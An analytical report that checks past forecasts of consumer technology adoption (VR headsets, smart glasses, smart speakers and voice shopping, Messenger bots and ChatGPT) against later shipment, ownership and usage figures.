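Days after PlayStation VR went on sale in October 2016, Jim Ryan, who ran Sony's PlayStation business in Europe, said that sales would reach "many hundreds of thousands". They did, though the forecast can be checked only roughly. Unlike outside analysts, Ryan had seen the pre-orders.

Google was less careful. At its developer conference in 2016, a product manager said the company intended Daydream, its phone-based VR system, to have "hundreds of millions of users", and suggested this would take a couple of years. He reasoned that the expensive phones that could run Daydream in 2016 would be mid-range a year later and cheap the year after. All makers together shipped at most about 33 million headsets from 2016 to 2018. His reasoning might have given a fair forecast of how many people would own a suitable phone, but those people would also have had to want a headset. Road to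 VR recommended the makers as the best source on expected sales, which was good advice for the first few months but not for Google's longer forecast.

### The Quest boom and the missing rebounds

The Quest 2, which needed neither a phone nor a PC, made up about 8.7 million (78%) of the 11.2 million VR and AR headsets shipped in 2021. That total was close to 2016's, but it was better evidence of demand because this time most people had paid for a complete headset.

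Many people were also stuck at home in 2021 with money to spend on entertainment. In March 2022, IDC forecast that shipments would grow another 46.9% that year and pass 50 million in 2026. Instead they fell to 8.8 million in 2022, which IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023) attributed to the ageing Quest 2, the reopening of economies and a lack of mass-market adoption. IDC kept expecting a recovery, forecasting growth for 2023 (*Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023*, 2023) and for 2024 (IDC, 2024).

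| Year | Shipments in the previous year | IDC's forecast, made that March | Shipments | Forecast divided by outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 11.2 million | 16.5 million | 8.8 million | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 8.8 million | 10.1 million | 6.7 million | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 9.7 million | 7.4 million | 1.3 |

A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than IDC's in all three years. Even on 20 December 2022, IDC's forecast of that year's total was 10% too high. Forecasting is difficult partly because makers sell so many headsets at Christmas. In 2021, they shipped almost half of the year's total in the last quarter.

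These one-year forecasts were much worse than the one for 2016, so a short horizon alone does not make a forecast reliable. In 2016 several big companies were stocking shops with new headsets, and Samsung was giving them away. After 2021 the total depended mostly on whether ordinary customers would buy another Quest.

### Apple Vision Pro

Apple launched the Vision Pro, a $3,499 mixed reality headset, early in 2024. That March, IDC named it as one of the products that would lift the market by 44.2% over the year, although Ubrani noted that its price put it out of reach for most people. IDC's release gave no separate forecast for the Vision Pro, so only the forecast for all headsets can be checked, which was 1.3 times the actual figure.

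Apple shipped 390,000 Vision Pros in 2024, according to IDC figures in Slashdot's *IDC Estimates Apple Shipped Just 45,000 Vision Pros Last Quarter*. That was more than half of the whole market's growth of about 670,000 units. The launch therefore raised the total, but mainly through Apple's own sales rather than by reviving demand for other headsets. Counterpoint Research (2025), which counts VR headsets separately from AR glasses, found that VR shipments fell by 12% that year. It also found that Vision Pro shipments declined in the last quarter "after the initial hype", although some businesses kept buying it.

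Apple's manufacturer stopped making the Vision Pro at the start of 2025. Apple released a version with a faster chip that October, and IDC expected Apple to ship just 45,000 headsets in the last quarter, normally the busiest of the year.

### The decline of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, IDC forecast that headset shipments would fall by 12% that year because of delayed launches, then grow by 87% in 2026 and pass the 2021 record. Those percentages imply about 12 million headsets in 2026. Shipments of VR and mixed reality headsets fell more steeply in 2025, by 42.8% on IDC's December estimate. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Model Shipments Tracker* put the decline in VR headsets at 28%. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) reports that Quest shipments fell by 42.3%, which implies shipments of about 3.2 million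 units that year.

The rebound has not come in 2026 either. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* reported that second-quarter shipments fell from a year earlier by 22.3% for mixed reality headsets and 37.6% for pure VR headsets. IDC's total still grew by 5.1% because it includes glasses with displays, which made up almost half of it. Omdia's total also includes such glasses, but it fell by 38.7% to 1.9 million in the first half of the year, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. The two firms clearly count the glasses market very differently, but both report a decline in headsets.

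Omdia expected 6.2 million headsets and display glasses for 2026. If that is about right, IDC's 2022 forecast of more than 50 million for the same year was at least eight times too high. Omdia has acknowledged that efforts to chart a predictable path to mass adoption for these devices "have consistently fallen short".

Part of this year's decline comes from demand from AI companies, which has made memory chips scarce and expensive. Meta raised the prices of its Quest headsets in April to cover the cost. Nobody in 2016 could have been expected to foresee this. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (VR & AR) Market Share* also attributes the 5% fall in VR shipments in the third quarter to a shortage of major new products and compelling uses. Demand from businesses has held up better, particularly in China, where companies use headsets to train robots and control them remotely.

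Zuckerberg has stopped promising regular new models. In October 2026 he said Meta would launch VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The next device, due in spring 2027, will cost $1,299.99, more than twice the price of the Rift in 2016.

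## Why did smart glasses fail after one launch and sell after another?

Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but contain electronics such as a camera, speakers or a small display. Google unveiled the best-known early pair, Google Glass, in 2012 and stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. In 2025, Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley, sold more than 7 million pairs, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026).

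Research firms forecast sales of about that size while Glass was on the market. The sales came later than the firms predicted, and mostly from glasses without a display, the feature they had expected people to pay for.

### Forecasts from the Glass years

Google Glass put a small screen above the wearer's right eye, next to a camera. In April 2013 Google began shipping a $1,500 test version to developers, and the research firm IHS published two forecasts, which PhoneArena's *IHS* reproduces. IHS forecast that makers could ship up to 6.6 million smart glasses in 2016 if developers wrote compelling programs, but only about 1 million in total through 2016 if they didn't. It thought the optimistic case more likely.

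Later that year BI Intelligence, Business Insider's research service, forecast that Google would be selling 21 million Glasses a year by the end of 2018, according to Business Insider's *Google Glass Will Become A Mainstream Product And Sell Millions By 2016*. Marketing Dive reported that BI Intelligence expected sales of a million in the year of release. Juniper Research forecast that annual shipments of smart glasses from all brands would rise from about 87,000 in 2013 to 10 million by 2018 (BGR's *Smart glasses shipments seen hitting 10 million by 2018* (2013)). That was less than half of what BI Intelligence expected from Google alone.

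As Glass struggled, forecasters changed who they expected to buy smart glasses but kept their shipment numbers. In November 2014 Juniper said that consumer interest had disappointed and that growth would come from businesses and healthcare, where staff would share devices. It thought shipments would not pass 10 million a year until 2018 (Rosenbaum, 2014, *Fewer than 10M Smart Glasses/Year to Ship by 2017, Juniper Says*), the same number and year as in its earlier forecast.

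ABI Research, another market-research firm, was more sceptical at first. Its *Ninety Million Wearable Computing Devices Will Be Shipped in 2014* (2014) correctly predicted that smart glasses would not be a significant commercial success that year. But its *Enterprise Fueling Growth for Augmented Reality Market* (2016) forecast 27 million shipments by 2021 for healthcare, industry and government.

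| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Nearest count | Forecast divided by count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IHS, April 2013 (optimistic case) | Smart glasses shipped in 2016 | 6.6 million | 160,000 | 41 |
| Juniper, November 2013 | Smart glasses shipped in 2018 | 10 million | 225,000 (in 2017) | 44 |
| BI Intelligence, 2013 | Google Glasses sold in 2018 | 21 million | No consumer sales | None |
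| ABI, July 2016 | Smart glasses shipped for workplaces in 2021 | 27 million | Under 2.5 million | Over 10 |

None of these counts measures exactly what its forecast predicted. The 2016 figure is IDC's count of augmented reality headsets. The 2017 figure, from ABI Research's *Smart glasses unit shipments worldwide in 2017 and 2022* (2018), is a year too early for Juniper's forecast, but even if shipments had tripled in 2018, the forecast would have been about 15 times too high. The limit for 2021 is IDC's total for all headsets minus Meta's Quest 2.

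Even IHS's pessimistic forecast of 1 million smart glasses over five years was probably too high. If makers shipped no more in 2014 or 2015 than in 2016, the total was about 600,000.

### What forecasters knew about the obstacles

BI Intelligence considered price the most important factor and assumed that Google would cut it from $1,500 to about $600 within two years. It also noted that Glass was far more conspicuous than other wearable devices, and that Google would have to resolve concerns about privacy and safety. Still, it thought that consumers would probably come to accept its appearance and that Google would "gradually sort out the barriers to social acceptance".

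IHS was more worried about what people would do with Glass. Its analyst Theo Ahadome said the device's usefulness was "not readily apparent", and that people value a device less if they use it only occasionally. Recording video drained the battery quickly, which made all-day use even harder. After Google withdrew Glass, ABI Research's *Smart Glasses Set for Significant Enterprise, Not Consumer, Adoption in 2015* named the lack of a specific use as a primary reason.

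The forecasters had listed most of the obstacles correctly. They made their larger forecasts by assuming that Google or outside developers would remove every obstacle within about five years.

### From Ray-Ban Stories to seven million pairs

Meta, then called Facebook, launched its first smart glasses with Ray-Ban in September 2021. Ray-Ban Stories cost $299 and had cameras, speakers and a microphone, but no display. They were much cheaper than BI Intelligence had assumed Glass would become, and they looked like ordinary Ray-Bans.

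Most buyers of Ray-Ban Stories soon stopped using them. Meta had sold 300,000 pairs by February 2023, but only 27,000 people used them each month, according to an internal document seen by the *Wall Street Journal* and described in UploadVR's *Ray-Ban Stories Reportedly Only 'Used Actively' By 10% Of Owners*. Buyers returned 13% of the pairs, citing problems with connectivity, battery life and importing photos and videos. According to Sherwood News' *Meta’s Ray-Ban smart glasses see little use* (2023), Meta had hoped to sell 478,000 pairs, about 1.6 times as many as it did. That is a modest error for a sales forecast, but using sales to estimate monthly use would have given a number about eleven times too high.

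The second model, Ray-Ban Meta, followed in October 2023. The *Journal* had expected it to do much the same things as the first, with a better battery, better cameras and a wider choice of frames. It also had a voice-controlled AI assistant. By February 2025 the companies had sold 2 million pairs, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025). EssilorLuxottica was by then planning to raise its production capacity to 10 million a year, according to heise online's *Meta sold seven million smart glasses*. Sales more than tripled in 2025, and UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* estimates total sales since the 2023 launch at about 9 million.

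It is hard to say which change made the glasses sell, because the technical improvements, the assistant and sales in more countries all came over the same few years. IDC's Jitesh Ubrani credits the Ray-Ban partnership, Meta's marketing and a design that people are not afraid to wear in public, but the 2021 model was also a Ray-Ban.

### Why two trackers report different growth

IDC counts smart glasses without displays separately from headsets. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that makers shipped about 2.25 million of these glasses in the first quarter of 2026, up 167% from a year earlier, and 2.7 million in all of 2024.

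Counterpoint Research reported faster growth, with shipments of what it calls AI glasses rising by 263% in the first half of 2026 (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). Of the glasses shipped, 96% had no display, and Meta made 94% of those, according to *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026).

The firms measured different periods and products. IDC counts models that mainly play audio as smart glasses, while Counterpoint leaves them out of its AI glasses category. Demand for basic audio glasses was already softening in late 2025, when AI glasses made up 88% of Counterpoint's wider smart glasses category (Eastern Mirror's *Global smart glasses shipments grew 139 per cent year‑on‑year*). That wider category grew by 212% in the first half of 2026, and Meta's share of it was 84%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global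 Smart Glasses Ecosystem & Market Trends H1 2026 Update* (2026). Including audio glasses therefore explains about half of the gap between Counterpoint's 263% and IDC's 167%.

IDC puts Meta's share lower still, at 69.2%, because it counts glasses and headsets together. IDC expects glasses with displays to make up about 18% of all smart glasses in 2026, far more than Counterpoint's 4% for the first half. IDC includes glasses that serve mainly as a private screen for games and films, which Counterpoint probably does not count as AI glasses.

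### Are people still using them?

Neither tracker measures how many people use the glasses, and EssilorLuxottica's sales figures don't either. If the share of owners who used the newer glasses each month was as low as it was for Ray-Ban Stories, the 9 million pairs sold by early 2026 would have had about 800,000 monthly users. If half of the pairs were in use, there would have been 4.5 million. Seeing people wear the glasses would not show that they use the electronics, because the glasses still work as sunglasses with the power off.

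Rising sales over more than two years make it less likely that most buyers were disappointed, since they would have warned their friends. But Quest headsets also sold well until 2021, and recent figures for glasses suggest that growth is slowing. Counterpoint's display-less shipments for the first half of 2026 were 258% above those of a year earlier but only 22% above the previous six months. About three-quarters of the year's increase had therefore happened by the second half of 2025. (Growing at all after a Christmas season is still impressive.)

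EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables rose by 20% at constant exchange rates in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with growth in shipments, because it includes Nuance Audio hearing glasses and depends on prices. In June, Meta had announced a cheaper line designed in-house (Eadicicco, *Meta is now designing its own, cheaper AI smart glasses*, 2026), which may have drawn buyers away from Ray-Bans. Still, sales of Ray-Ban Metas did slow from earlier in the year, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*.

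The unease about cameras that surrounded Glass has also returned. In August 2026, *Meta glasses face more challenges* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that HateAid, a German non-profit, had recently filed a criminal complaint seeking to ban the sale of glasses that can record. It also reported that several British pubs, restaurants and theatres had barred Meta's glasses, as had the hacker conference DEF CON, and that some owners were having the recording light drilled out. In October, *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the European Data Protection Board had recommended clearer recording indicators.

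Schoon (2026) pointed out in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* that the backlash had not stopped people from buying the glasses in the first half of the year. It is unclear whether the backlash contributed to the slower third quarter. Bans could reduce lasting use more than first purchases, especially among people with prescription lenses, who can't simply take their glasses off at the door.

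### Open forecasts to 2030

The latest forecasts are again for tens of millions of units, but for differently defined products:

| Forecaster | What it counts | Starting level | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC, June 2026 | Smart glasses without displays | 13.6 million in 2026 (forecast) | 27.3 million in 2030 |
| IDC, June 2026 | Glasses with displays | 3 million in 2026 (forecast) | 12.2 million in 2030 |
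| Omdia, September 2025 | AI glasses | 5.1 million in 2025 (forecast) | 35 million in 2030 |
| ABI | Augmented reality glasses for consumers, without displays | 680,000 in 2024 | 28 million in 2030 |

ABI's forecast in *No-Display AR Glasses Shipments to Reach 28M by 2030* looks close to IDC's for display-less glasses, but ABI's figure for 2024 is a quarter of IDC's, so the two firms are clearly counting different things. ABI forecasts that shipments will grow about 41-fold in six years, while IDC forecasts that they will only double in four.

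Omdia's *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026* forecast too few shipments for its first year, 2025. Makers shipped 8.7 million AI glasses that year, according to Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026). The forecast was only 59% of that, even though Omdia made it in September. Shipments would now need to grow by 32% a year to reach 35 million in 2030, instead of the 47% Omdia originally expected.

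To reach the 13.6 million that IDC forecasts for 2026, makers would have to ship an average of 3.8 million display-less glasses in each of the last three quarters, two-thirds more than in the first. In March Ubrani and Llamas also predicted that glasses with displays would outsell virtual and mixed reality headsets by 2027. IDC now expects this to happen in 2026, partly because headset shipments are falling.

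### Were the early forecasts right but early?

If all AI glasses count, shipments in 2025 passed the 6.6 million that IHS had forecast, nine years late. If IDC is right, shipments in 2026 will pass the 10 million that Juniper had forecast, eight years late. BI Intelligence's forecast of 21 million was for Google Glass alone, so Meta's sales don't count toward it.

IHS, however, defined smart glasses as wearable computers with a head-mounted display. IDC expects shipments of such glasses to grow from 3 million in 2026 to 12.2 million in 2030. If they grow steadily, they will reach 6.6 million in 2029, thirteen years later than IHS forecast. Many of them will be screens for watching films or playing games, whereas IHS had in mind glasses that provide information about nearby people and places.

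IHS described something close to the product that sold. In its pessimistic case, smart glasses would be little more than wearable cameras, and few people would want them. Its analyst also thought hardware mattered less for Glass than for any other recent personal communications device, whereas Ubrani attributes much of Meta's success to how the glasses look.

Sales of glasses without a display don't show that the early forecasts were right, because those glasses don't meet IHS's definition of smart glasses. If forecasters can change the product, the customer and the date after the fact, they can eventually make almost any forecast of growth come true. A forecast can still hold when a product gains new features. The smartphones of 2013 had an app store and did far more than the iPhone of 2007, but smartphone forecasts still applied to them because they met the 2007 definition of a smartphone.

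The change of definition also matters to anyone who acted on the forecast. A developer who trusted IHS in 2013 and wrote augmented reality programs for Glass would have lost their consumer market in 2015. They couldn't have moved those programs to the Ray-Ban Meta later, because it has no screen.

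## Did people who bought voice assistants use them as forecast?

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests. In 2014 Amazon released the Echo, a home loudspeaker with an assistant called Alexa, and Google and Apple later released smart speakers too. These speakers sold far better than early smart glasses. Forecasters had also predicted that people would use voice assistants to search the web and shop, but those forecasts were much less accurate.

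### How far smart speakers spread

Makers shipped 6.5 million smart speakers worldwide in 2016 and 166.2 million in 2020, according to figures from the research firm Kagan in Tech Monitor. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) gives the share of Americans aged 12 and over who owned one:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
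| 7% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 39% |

Ownership rose fivefold in five years and then hardly moved until 2025. The jump to 39% may be partly sampling noise. A month after Edison's latest survey, Pew Research Center surveyed more than twice as many people and found that 35% of adults had a smart speaker (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Household figures are higher because a family can share one speaker. The research firm Parks Associates found a smart speaker or smart display in half of American homes with internet access, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

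Smart speakers therefore reached a mass market, but ownership levelled off far below that of smartphones. A logistic curve through the 2018 and 2019 surveys, with a ceiling of 100%, would have predicted 72% ownership in 2026. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that shipments will fall by 6% this year, partly because people are keeping their old speakers for longer.

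### Half of all searches by 2020

For years, marketers repeated the claim that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020. It goes back to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In September 2014 he predicted that within five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images" (VentureBeat, 2014). That year he also told *Fast Company* that at least half of searches would be "either through images or speech". About 10% of Baidu's queries were spoken at the time, and far fewer used images.

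In CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, Ng said that a speech recogniser with 95% accuracy gets one word in 20 wrong, which annoys people enough that they seldom use it. He expected the same people to start using speech recognition all the time as accuracy approached 99.9%.

The internet analyst Mary Meeker quoted Ng's forecast in her widely read *Internet Trends* report, and others then repeated it without mentioning image searches. Many of them credited Comscore. The search-analytics firm SISTRIX checked the Comscore study that people cited and didn't find the figure in it. When Brodie Clark, who works in search-engine optimisation, emailed Comscore in January 2020, the company denied publishing the prediction and named Ng as the source.

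The forecast date had also moved later, since five years from September 2014 was September 2019. The claim was no longer tied to China, where people had more reason to speak to their phones because typing Chinese characters is slow. A researcher's guess about the technology he was developing had come to look like a neutral measurement firm's finding.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the share of searches made by voice in 2020. The nearest figure is from 2016, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 20% of American searches in the Google app and on Android were by voice. SISTRIX points out that Google counted commands such as "set the alarm" as voice queries. The figure also left out searches on desktop computers, where people mostly type, so the share of all searches must have been lower.

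Voice use doesn't seem to have grown much afterwards. SISTRIX surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2017 and November 2019, and found no significant increase in the use of voice assistants. The surveys counted people rather than queries, so existing users could have been searching by voice more often. If the share stayed at 20% or below, the popular version of the claim was at least 2.5 times too high. Checking Ng's own version would require Baidu's 2019 count of spoken and image queries, which does not seem to be public.

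Gartner similarly forecast that people would do 30% of their web browsing without a screen by 2020. SISTRIX traced this forecast to a Google survey in which people who already used voice search described how they used it. The survey therefore could not measure how common voice search was.

### A wager on voice interfaces

Some AI researchers bet on whether voice interfaces would become the standard way to use intelligent assistants. *The AI Bookie*, a column in *AI Magazine*, published the bet as part of a project to collect predictions that a judge could settle unambiguously when they came due.

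Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, who ran the column, say that writing such a bet took several months. The two sides had to agree on a statement that could clearly turn out true or false, and working on it often changed what they disagreed about. Ng could have made his forecast this clear by adding a few words to specify that it referred to the share of Baidu's queries in September 2019 that users entered by speech or image, as counted by Baidu.

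The organisers also worked out a general method for settling bets, which is to count the papers at major AI conferences that support each side. That may work for scientific questions, but it is a poor method for questions about the public's habits, because researchers can write many papers about an interface that few people use.

It isn't known who won the wager. The organisers mentioned it again in a later column without giving a result, and none seems to have appeared since. They had trouble finding other researchers willing to bet, and suspected that one reason was the 50% chance of being publicly wrong.

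### Forty billion dollars of voice shopping

*The talking shop* (2018), by the consultancy OC&C, forecast in March 2018 that Americans would spend $40 billion a year through voice shopping by 2022, or 6% of all online spending. It put the 2017 figure at $1.8 billion, usually rounded to $2 billion. For the United Kingdom, OC&C's *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018) forecast growth from £0.2 billion to £3.5 billion.

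*Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018), an article on the trade site Voicebot, gives enough of OC&C's figures to see what the American forecast required. In 2017, 13% of households had a smart speaker, 36% of owners shopped with it, and those who did spent $300 a year. OC&C expected 55% of households to have one by 2022. This is how far each change could have taken the total:

| Change from 2017 | Voice shopping per year |
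| --- | --- |
| None | $1.8 billion |
| 55% of households own a speaker | $7.6 billion |
| Every owner also shops by voice | $21 billion |
| Each shopper also spends $570 instead of $300 | $40 billion |

Growth in ownership could therefore account for less than a fifth of the $40 billion. The rest would have required a large change in how owners used their speakers. OC&C's ownership forecast was fairly close, though it expected the growth too soon. Parks Associates' figure for 2026 is still slightly below 55%, even though it includes smart displays and excludes homes without internet access.

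There is no good count of what Americans spent by voice in 2022, so the $40 billion forecast can be checked only roughly. Statista's *Number of smart speaker mobile commerce users in the United States* forecasts about 33 million smart speaker shoppers for that year, including people who only researched products or added them to a cart. If each had spent OC&C's $300, the total would have been about $10 billion. On that estimate the $40 billion forecast was four times too high, and probably more, because many of the 33 million may have bought nothing.

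By 2020, eMarketer had cut its estimate of the number of Americans who would buy something through a smart speaker that year from 24 million to 22 million, according to MediaPost's *Forecast Lowered For Purchases Via Smart Speaker*. The forecaster attributed the cut to the awkwardness of buying things you can't see.

### Two percent or twenty-six?

Within months of OC&C's forecast, the technology news site The Information, citing two people briefed on Amazon's internal figures, reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far in 2018. It also reported that about 90% of those who tried it had not done so again, which implies that roughly one owner in 500 had made a second purchase.

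Amazon disputed the numbers and said that "millions of customers use Alexa to shop", according to Retail Dive. Amazon had sold about 50 million Alexa devices, so 2% would be about a million buyers. But The Information also reported that 20% of owners had asked Alexa about things like deals and deliveries. If Amazon counted that as shopping, its statement and the 2% figure could both be true.

Surveys from around the same time found many more voice shoppers. Voicebot ran some of them, including one with the software company Voysis, and the broadcaster NPR ran another with Edison Research. *Alexa Voice Shopping Is Way Less Popular Than We Thought* (Tom's Guide, 2018) compares several of the results.

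| Source | What smart speaker owners had done | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Information | Bought by voice so far in 2018 (Alexa only) | 2% |
| Voicebot and Voysis | Bought by voice every month | 16% |
| NPR and Edison Research | Ordered a product they had not bought before | 17% |
| NPR and Edison Research | Added a product to a shopping cart | 25% |
| Voicebot, June 2018 | Ever bought by voice | 26% |
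| OC&C | Used the speaker for shopping (US and UK) | 36% |

Some of the gap comes from how voice shopping is defined. The count is higher if it includes people who bought something by voice only in earlier years, or who put something in a cart but didn't pay for it. Tom's Guide suggests that Amazon's figures may have been worldwide and limited to smart speakers, while several of the surveys were American and some included phones. Voicebot attributed more than half of voice purchases to smartphones.

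Different definitions can't fully explain the gap. Anyone who buys by voice every month has also bought by voice this year, so 16% and 2% can't both be right for the same group. Memory may account for some of the difference. Someone who tells Alexa to add paper towels to a cart and pays on a phone that evening might remember this as a voice purchase, while the company might not record it as one.

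OC&C's forecast depended more on how many people shopped by voice regularly than on how many had tried it. In a 2020 survey by eMarketer and Bizrate Insights, 2% of respondents said they regularly used voice shopping tools and 63% said they had no interest in them (Carpenter, 2022, *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?*).

### Timers, music and a $5 billion loss

Unlike buyers of Ray-Ban Stories, most people who bought Echoes kept using them. According to internal documents described in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021), 15% to 25% of new Alexa users in some years were no longer active in their second week. In *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021), Amazon said that the vast majority of customers were still active after a month and that tens of millions used Alexa every day.

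Buyers mainly used voice assistants to set timers, play music and ask simple questions. According to an internal Amazon memo, new users discovered half of the features they would ever use within three hours, although Amazon said this finding was from 2016 and no longer held. An analyst who looked only at retention would have thought the Echo was doing well and missed how little people used it for what Amazon intended, which included shopping.

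Amazon had bet a lot of money on those other uses. It sold Echoes at a loss to get Alexa into as many homes as possible, hoping to earn the money back through its other services. In 2018 it projected a loss of $5 per device for 2021. On 37 million speakers, roughly its share of worldwide shipments in 2020, that would be less than $200 million. Alexa itself was a much larger expense, with more than 10,000 employees and projected fixed costs of $4.2 billion for 2021.

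In November 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's devices business had been losing more than $5 billion a year. That figure covers all of Amazon's hardware as well as Alexa. Days later the *New York Times* reported that the division would be most affected by about 10,000 layoffs.

### What Alexa+ has changed

In 2025 Amazon began releasing Alexa+, a version of its assistant built on generative AI, the technology behind text chatbots. Amazon had little need to sell new hardware first. By January 2026 it had sold more than 600 million Alexa devices, and 97% of all those it had shipped could run Alexa+ (Gülen, 2026, *Amazon*). Alexa+ now comes free with Prime, Amazon's membership programme, and also works in an app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*).

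People do seem to talk to Alexa+ more than to the old Alexa. Early in 2026, when Alexa+ was still in early access, customers were using it two to three times as often, according to Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI*. Amazon (2026) gave the same ratio in October, when it said that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa experiences. The ratio therefore doesn't seem to have fallen as more people joined, even though early users tend to be enthusiasts. On Fire TV, Amazon's television system, the number of conversations roughly doubled, according to Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*.

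It is less clear that this has revived the smart speaker. Amazon declined to tell Modern Retail (2026) whether people used Alexa+ most on Echo devices, in the app or in the browser. It said that more people were trying the website each week, and that most customers had conversations about things like opinions and personal decisions.

Amazon's shopping figures are even harder to compare with the forecasts of 2018. More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to autumn 2026, and their interactions with it rose by 570% (Constantin, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, 2026). But the assistant runs in Amazon's shopping app and on its website as well as on Echo devices (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026), so many of those customers may never have spoken to it. In May it replaced Rufus, a shopping chatbot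 that already had more than 300 million users in 2025.

American customers who use the assistant also spend 50% more per order than those who don't, up from the 40% that Customer Experience Dive (2026) reported for the previous quarter. This doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because shoppers may be more likely to ask for help when buying something expensive. Amazon has not said how much of the spending is by voice.

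## Why did the chatbots of 2016 fade and ChatGPT pass a billion users?

A chatbot converses in writing, as a voice assistant does aloud. In April 2016 Facebook let businesses build chatbots for Messenger, its messaging app. Facebook expected too much of them, and within a year some of its first partners were dropping theirs. In November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which far exceeded the expectations of OpenAI's own staff and had more than a billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026.

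### The Messenger bots of 2016

Mark Zuckerberg presented the bots in a speech at Facebook's developer conference, transcribed by The Singju Post. He argued that nobody likes calling a business or installing a new app for each one, so people should be able to message a business as they would a friend. Messenger users could order from 1-800-Flowers or get a daily digest from CNN. He predicted that Messenger would be "the next big platform" for private sharing and connecting people with services, and Facebook planned to build it up over five years.

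Much of the optimism about bots came from the size of Messenger's audience, which *Messenger Platform at F8* (Marcus, 2016) put at over 900 million people a month. Nieman Lab thought the bots' main appeal was that they appeared inside an app people already used all the time. But people used Messenger mostly to talk to friends, and nobody knew how many of them wanted to talk to a florist's bot. Google also inferred demand from potential reach that year, when it counted the phones that could run its VR system.

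Most of the forecasts were too vague to score. After a demonstration of a bot from the shopping service Spring, David Marcus, who ran Messenger, told the audience that they would spend "a lot more money than you think", according to Fortune (2016). In International Business Times' *Facebook's Zuckerberg Releases Messenger Platform With Bot Store And Live Video API*, the head of a programming school predicted many successful small businesses based on chatbots. Gartner was more specific. According to Netimperative, it estimated that 85% of customer interactions would not need a human representative by the end of the decade. No published count seems to measure that share, which also covered much more than Messenger. The research firm Forrester was more sceptical and put chatbots on its 2016 list of hyped technologies.

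Early in 2017 Facebook said it was "refocusing" its use of AI because its bots could handle only 30% of requests without human help, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*. The clothing retailer Everlane, one of Facebook's first partners, dropped its bot and returned to email. Spring's customers found its bot hard to use. Syd Lawrence, whose company built bots, said in The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) that they could be useful but that "we're way away from AI being really useful".

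This evidence is about requests and brands. Facebook does not seem to have published how many people who tried a bot came back, so there is no retention rate to compare with those for Alexa or Ray-Ban Stories.

Facebook also introduced a more ambitious assistant, M, in 2015, which was meant to answer questions and carry out many kinds of errands. When the software could not understand a request, a team of people took over. Facebook never expanded the test beyond about 2,000 Americans and closed it in January 2018 (The Register, *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M*, 2018).

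### What OpenAI expected in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", a trial version meant to gather feedback. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* a year later that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users after five days. One employee who joined before the launch later said on the podcast BG2Pod that they claimed no credit for "predicting ChatGPT".

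OpenAI did not announce ChatGPT in advance, so outsiders could not forecast its first weeks. The staff bets are the closest thing to a launch forecast, and they were too low by a factor of at least ten. But they were guesses about first use, and a free website can attract a million curious visitors and then lose them.

### Counting to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its release, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI later switched to reporting weekly users, a stricter measure. Several of the weekly figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), two more come from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as quoted by Willison (2025), and the latest comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

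| Date | Users | Measure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly | Fortune |
| February 2025 | 400 million | Weekly | The Next Web |
| March 2025 | 500 million | Weekly | Willison |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly | Willison |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly | The Next Web |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | Almost 1 billion | Weekly | The Next Web |
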